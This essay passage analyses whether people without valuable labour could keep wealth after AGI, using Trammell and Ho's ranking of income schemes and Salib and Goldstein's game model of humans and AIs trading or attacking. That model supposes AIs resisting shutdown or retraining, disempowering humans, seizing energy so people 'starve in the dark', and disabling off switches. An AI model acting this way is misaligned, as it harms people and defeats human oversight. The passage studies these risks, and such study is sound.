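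Hanson's comparison is too comforting in one respect. A retiree abroad usually has a consul who can complain for her, and she can go home if her hosts raise her taxes, but the accountant has no other economy to move to.

### When robbing one owner frightens the rest

The accountant's best protection, like M's, would be that stronger people rely on the same law. Suppose she and people like her hold a share $h$ of all wealth. If the other owners seize it, they have everything instead of $1-h$. But each of them then faces an extra probability $q$ that a later coalition will take everything he has. Seizing her share benefits them if

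$$1-q > 1-h, \quad \text{so when } q < h.$$

A group with 1% of the wealth is therefore safe from purely selfish owners if robbing it would add 2 percentage points to everyone else's risk, while a group with 40% is safe only if robbing it would add more than 40 points. A modest claim on an enormous economy may be safer than a large one, which supports Hanson's hope for a comfortable but not central place.

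People who trust property law often mention the Amish, a Christian group in North America that avoids much modern technology. Their neighbours could easily outvote them and take their farms, but the farms are a tiny part of the country's wealth, and a law that took people's land for avoiding technology would alarm other landowners. However, the Amish farm and trade, so they do have something to offer others.

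Pensioners are a closer match, since most no longer work and younger people still pay for them. But pensioners vote, their children care about them, and workers expect to grow old. Trammell and Ho (2026) add a case that is harder to attribute to leverage in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI and robots that could replace human workers. They point out that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to destitute and disabled people, whose labour employers don't value much. They write that no law of nature prevents such transfers from continuing indefinitely.

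These transfers show that voters will support people who produce little, but they are weaker evidence of what machine owners or AI systems would do. A taxpayer can imagine needing similar help after an accident or for a disabled child. The owner of a thousand robot factories may love his relatives but will never need a state pension, and an AI system can't become an elderly human. If neither affection nor the fear of sharing her fate protects the accountant, her safety depends on her opponents being unable to agree to rob only her.

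### A game in which trade keeps the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose profit from trade as another reason for AI systems to respect property. They model a game between humans and AIs whose goals humans don't share. An AI company has reason to shut down or retrain such a system, and the system has reason to resist. Each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone.

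| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

Salib and Goldstein then let the two sides trade. Each side earns 3 from an honest deal and 1 if they don't trade. Without courts, a cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0, so nobody trades. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation, cheating earns only 2, so both sides keep their word. After 1,667 honest deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the law should let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. An AI with these rights would have a stake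 in the courts that also protect the accountant.

The numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. That isn't always so. If each deal is worth $\delta$ times as much as the one before, endless trade is worth

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta},$$

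which exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. At 0.999 it is worth 3,000, and no number of extra deals can raise it further. A 1 in 1,000 chance after each deal that humans will have nothing left to sell would have the same effect, just as the risk of losing future revenue did for the rulers who protected Jewish communities.

An AI could also trade first and attack later. In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 however long the two sides have traded. In reality, it would probably keep what it had already earned, so it would compare the gains from attacking with the gains from future trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result requires a game with no fixed end. If both sides knew which deal would be the last, each would plan to attack then, so each would want to attack just before the other did, and the same reasoning would repeat back to the first deal.

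Even with endless trade, mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights early, while humans could still exploit them, would be a believable sign that humans want peace, because humans would be giving something up.

In this argument, courts can enforce a contract for a vaccine but not a mutual promise never to attack, because a successful attacker would leave no court to sue in. Neither side can credibly promise to leave the courts alone either, so trade has to give both sides a reason to do so. The model also assumes that police and soldiers enforce the law by default, which is less safe to assume if they are AI systems loyal to one side.

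### When people have nothing left to sell

By assumption, nobody needs the accountant's labour, so the trade argument may not apply to her. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their case fails if human labour loses its value to AIs. People could still sell land or minerals, but only until the AIs had bought what they wanted.

They think human work could stay valuable for a long time because of comparative advantage, which means being able to do a job while giving up less than someone else would. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, and Betty is an accountant who charges $300 to prepare Alice's tax return. Alice could do it herself in half an hour, twice as fast as Betty, but she would give up $500 of legal work, so she hires Betty.

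AIs can copy themselves, so they would run short of chips or electricity before they ran short of time. If chips were the limit, an AI might pay people to maintain its computers and save its own processing for more valuable work. If energy were the limit, people would compete with the AI for it, because they need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein write that the AI would then want to seize the world's power production and let humans "starve in the dark". Whether people keep their property would depend on which input was scarce.

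Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today, and Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks. But the groups in these studies could also work, vote or fight. Salib and Goldstein also note that foreign companies and non-citizens often have secure property without full political rights, because governments that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of their business. A government would lose no such benefits by heavily taxing a person who sells nothing.

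One of Salib and Goldstein's own arguments counts against a promised income. They consider giving AIs only a right not to be deleted, while humans keep putting them to work. An AI would get 1,000 by fighting, so it will obey only if humans leave it at least that much. If a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, this leaves humans with at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. In that case, no version of the right can keep the peace. More generally, Salib and Goldstein think AIs would doubt any right that costs humans money and earns humans nothing back. The accountant has the same reason to doubt her government payment, since other people have to give up every dollar she receives.

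Wealth can even attract attackers. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which took all its victims' assets and used them to find more victims. Many rich merchants of Jewish descent disappeared this way. The seizures hurt the whole country because they made foreign merchants reluctant to deal with Portugal. Even so, the king and the nobles could do little to stop them. In terms of the earlier inequality, $q$ was high for many people other than those who decided on the seizures.

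When the takers are also the ones at risk, an obvious distinction can lower $q$, as with group C in the three-group model. The distinction between humans and machines is among the most obvious. AIs might also agree on a victim more easily than people do. Salib and Goldstein suggest that millions of copies of one AI with identical goals could act as a single decision-maker.

Human owners would find it harder to separate the accountant from themselves, but they could take her wealth without openly abolishing property rights. A heavy tax on land or energy could use up her savings while owners of productive machines paid it easily. People who control a company could pay its profits to themselves as salaries instead of dividends, or sell the company cheaply to another one they own. Laws protecting small shareholders forbid much of this self-dealing today, but she would have to notice what had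 happened and win in court against opponents with far better AI.

Without legal protection, how much a shareholder could keep depends on the damage people could do in a fight. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war between people and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40% from war, so it would prefer any peace that gave it more. But if the AIs had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, they could expect about 98% and would prefer peace only if people kept less than about 2%. That might still be a fortune, but people would keep it because of the damage they could do, and owning shares would not increase that damage.

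### Who can stop the payments

Trammell and Ho rank ways of sharing AI wealth by how much control they give people over the capital, meaning the machines and companies that produce the income. Charity from the owners gives people the least control. Next is a universal basic income, which is a regular cash payment from the state. Then comes a sovereign wealth fund, a pool of investments that the state owns, such as the Alaskan fund that pays residents dividends. Universal basic capital goes further by giving people shares of their own. People have the most control when each owns a share of the machines and has a switch to shut that share down.

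| Scheme | Who must act for payment to continue | Who could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charity | Owners who keep giving | The owners |
| Annual payment from taxes | Companies that pay tax, officials who pay it out | A legislature, officials who withhold the money, or companies that move away |
| State fund | Companies that pay dividends, fund managers who pass them on | The government, by spending the money on something else |
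| Individual shares | Company boards that declare dividends, registrars who record who owns what | Controlling shareholders, a legislature that taxes or cancels the shares, or whoever controls the register |
| Shares with off switches | The same people, while owners keep working switches | The same people, if they can disable the switches or ignore the lost output |

Trammell and Ho describe the common worry that an annual payment may not last, because the state may eventually stop supporting workers if it no longer needs them. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, when countries benefited from educated workers, and workers crowded into cities could strike. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic. When one rich person evades tax today, the others in effect punish him, because their taxes pay for the courts that pursue him. Each of them keeps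 paying because he would be punished too if he stopped.

Rich people could sustain charity by cooperating only with those who gave their share each year. Trammell and Ho observe that nobody proposes relying on such charity, because a shock or a new bargain among the rich could end it. A tax-funded payment is safer while ordinary voters can still change the government. If their votes stopped mattering, the payment would depend on much the same bargain among the rich as charity does.

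A state fund protects people against companies better than it protects them against their own state. Unlike a tax, which a company can avoid by moving, the fund receives dividends even if the company moves, and it can vote as a shareholder. But it also puts everybody's money in one place, controlled by the people who command the police. And a government that lives on dividends has less need to bargain with taxpayers.

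Dividends from individual shares don't pass through the state, so an official who wants to stop them has to do something unusual. But company boards can normally decide to pay no dividend, so a law promising a fixed sum each month may give the accountant a firmer legal claim to income than her shares do. Shares also don't provide for people born later, unless parents pass theirs on or the state keeps giving shares to newborns, which would be another recurring transfer.

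Off switches held by the machines' owners would replace the strike as a source of leverage. If people who owned a tenth of the machines switched them off, output would fall by roughly a tenth, and those owners would lose their own income too. Trammell and Ho warn of immense risks if a government implemented this badly, and use the idea mainly to show what direct control would mean. Salib and Goldstein suggest a similar system for humanity as a whole, which could cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs attacked. Both ideas restore people's leverage instead of relying on law to work without it, and both fail if whoever commands the machines can disable the device.

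The accountant would probably be safest with ordinary shares, the same kind that founders, banks and foreign investors hold. Cutting her annual payment would threaten none of these people and might lower their taxes, so $q$ would be close to zero. Cancelling her shares would worry them, unless her shares were legally distinguishable from theirs. Trammell and Ho mention that shares for citizens might carry no votes, and that the state might restrict their sale to keep people from selling them and ending up poor. Such limits could prevent much hardship, but they would also put her shares in a separate class, which a later government could cancel without touching anyone else's.
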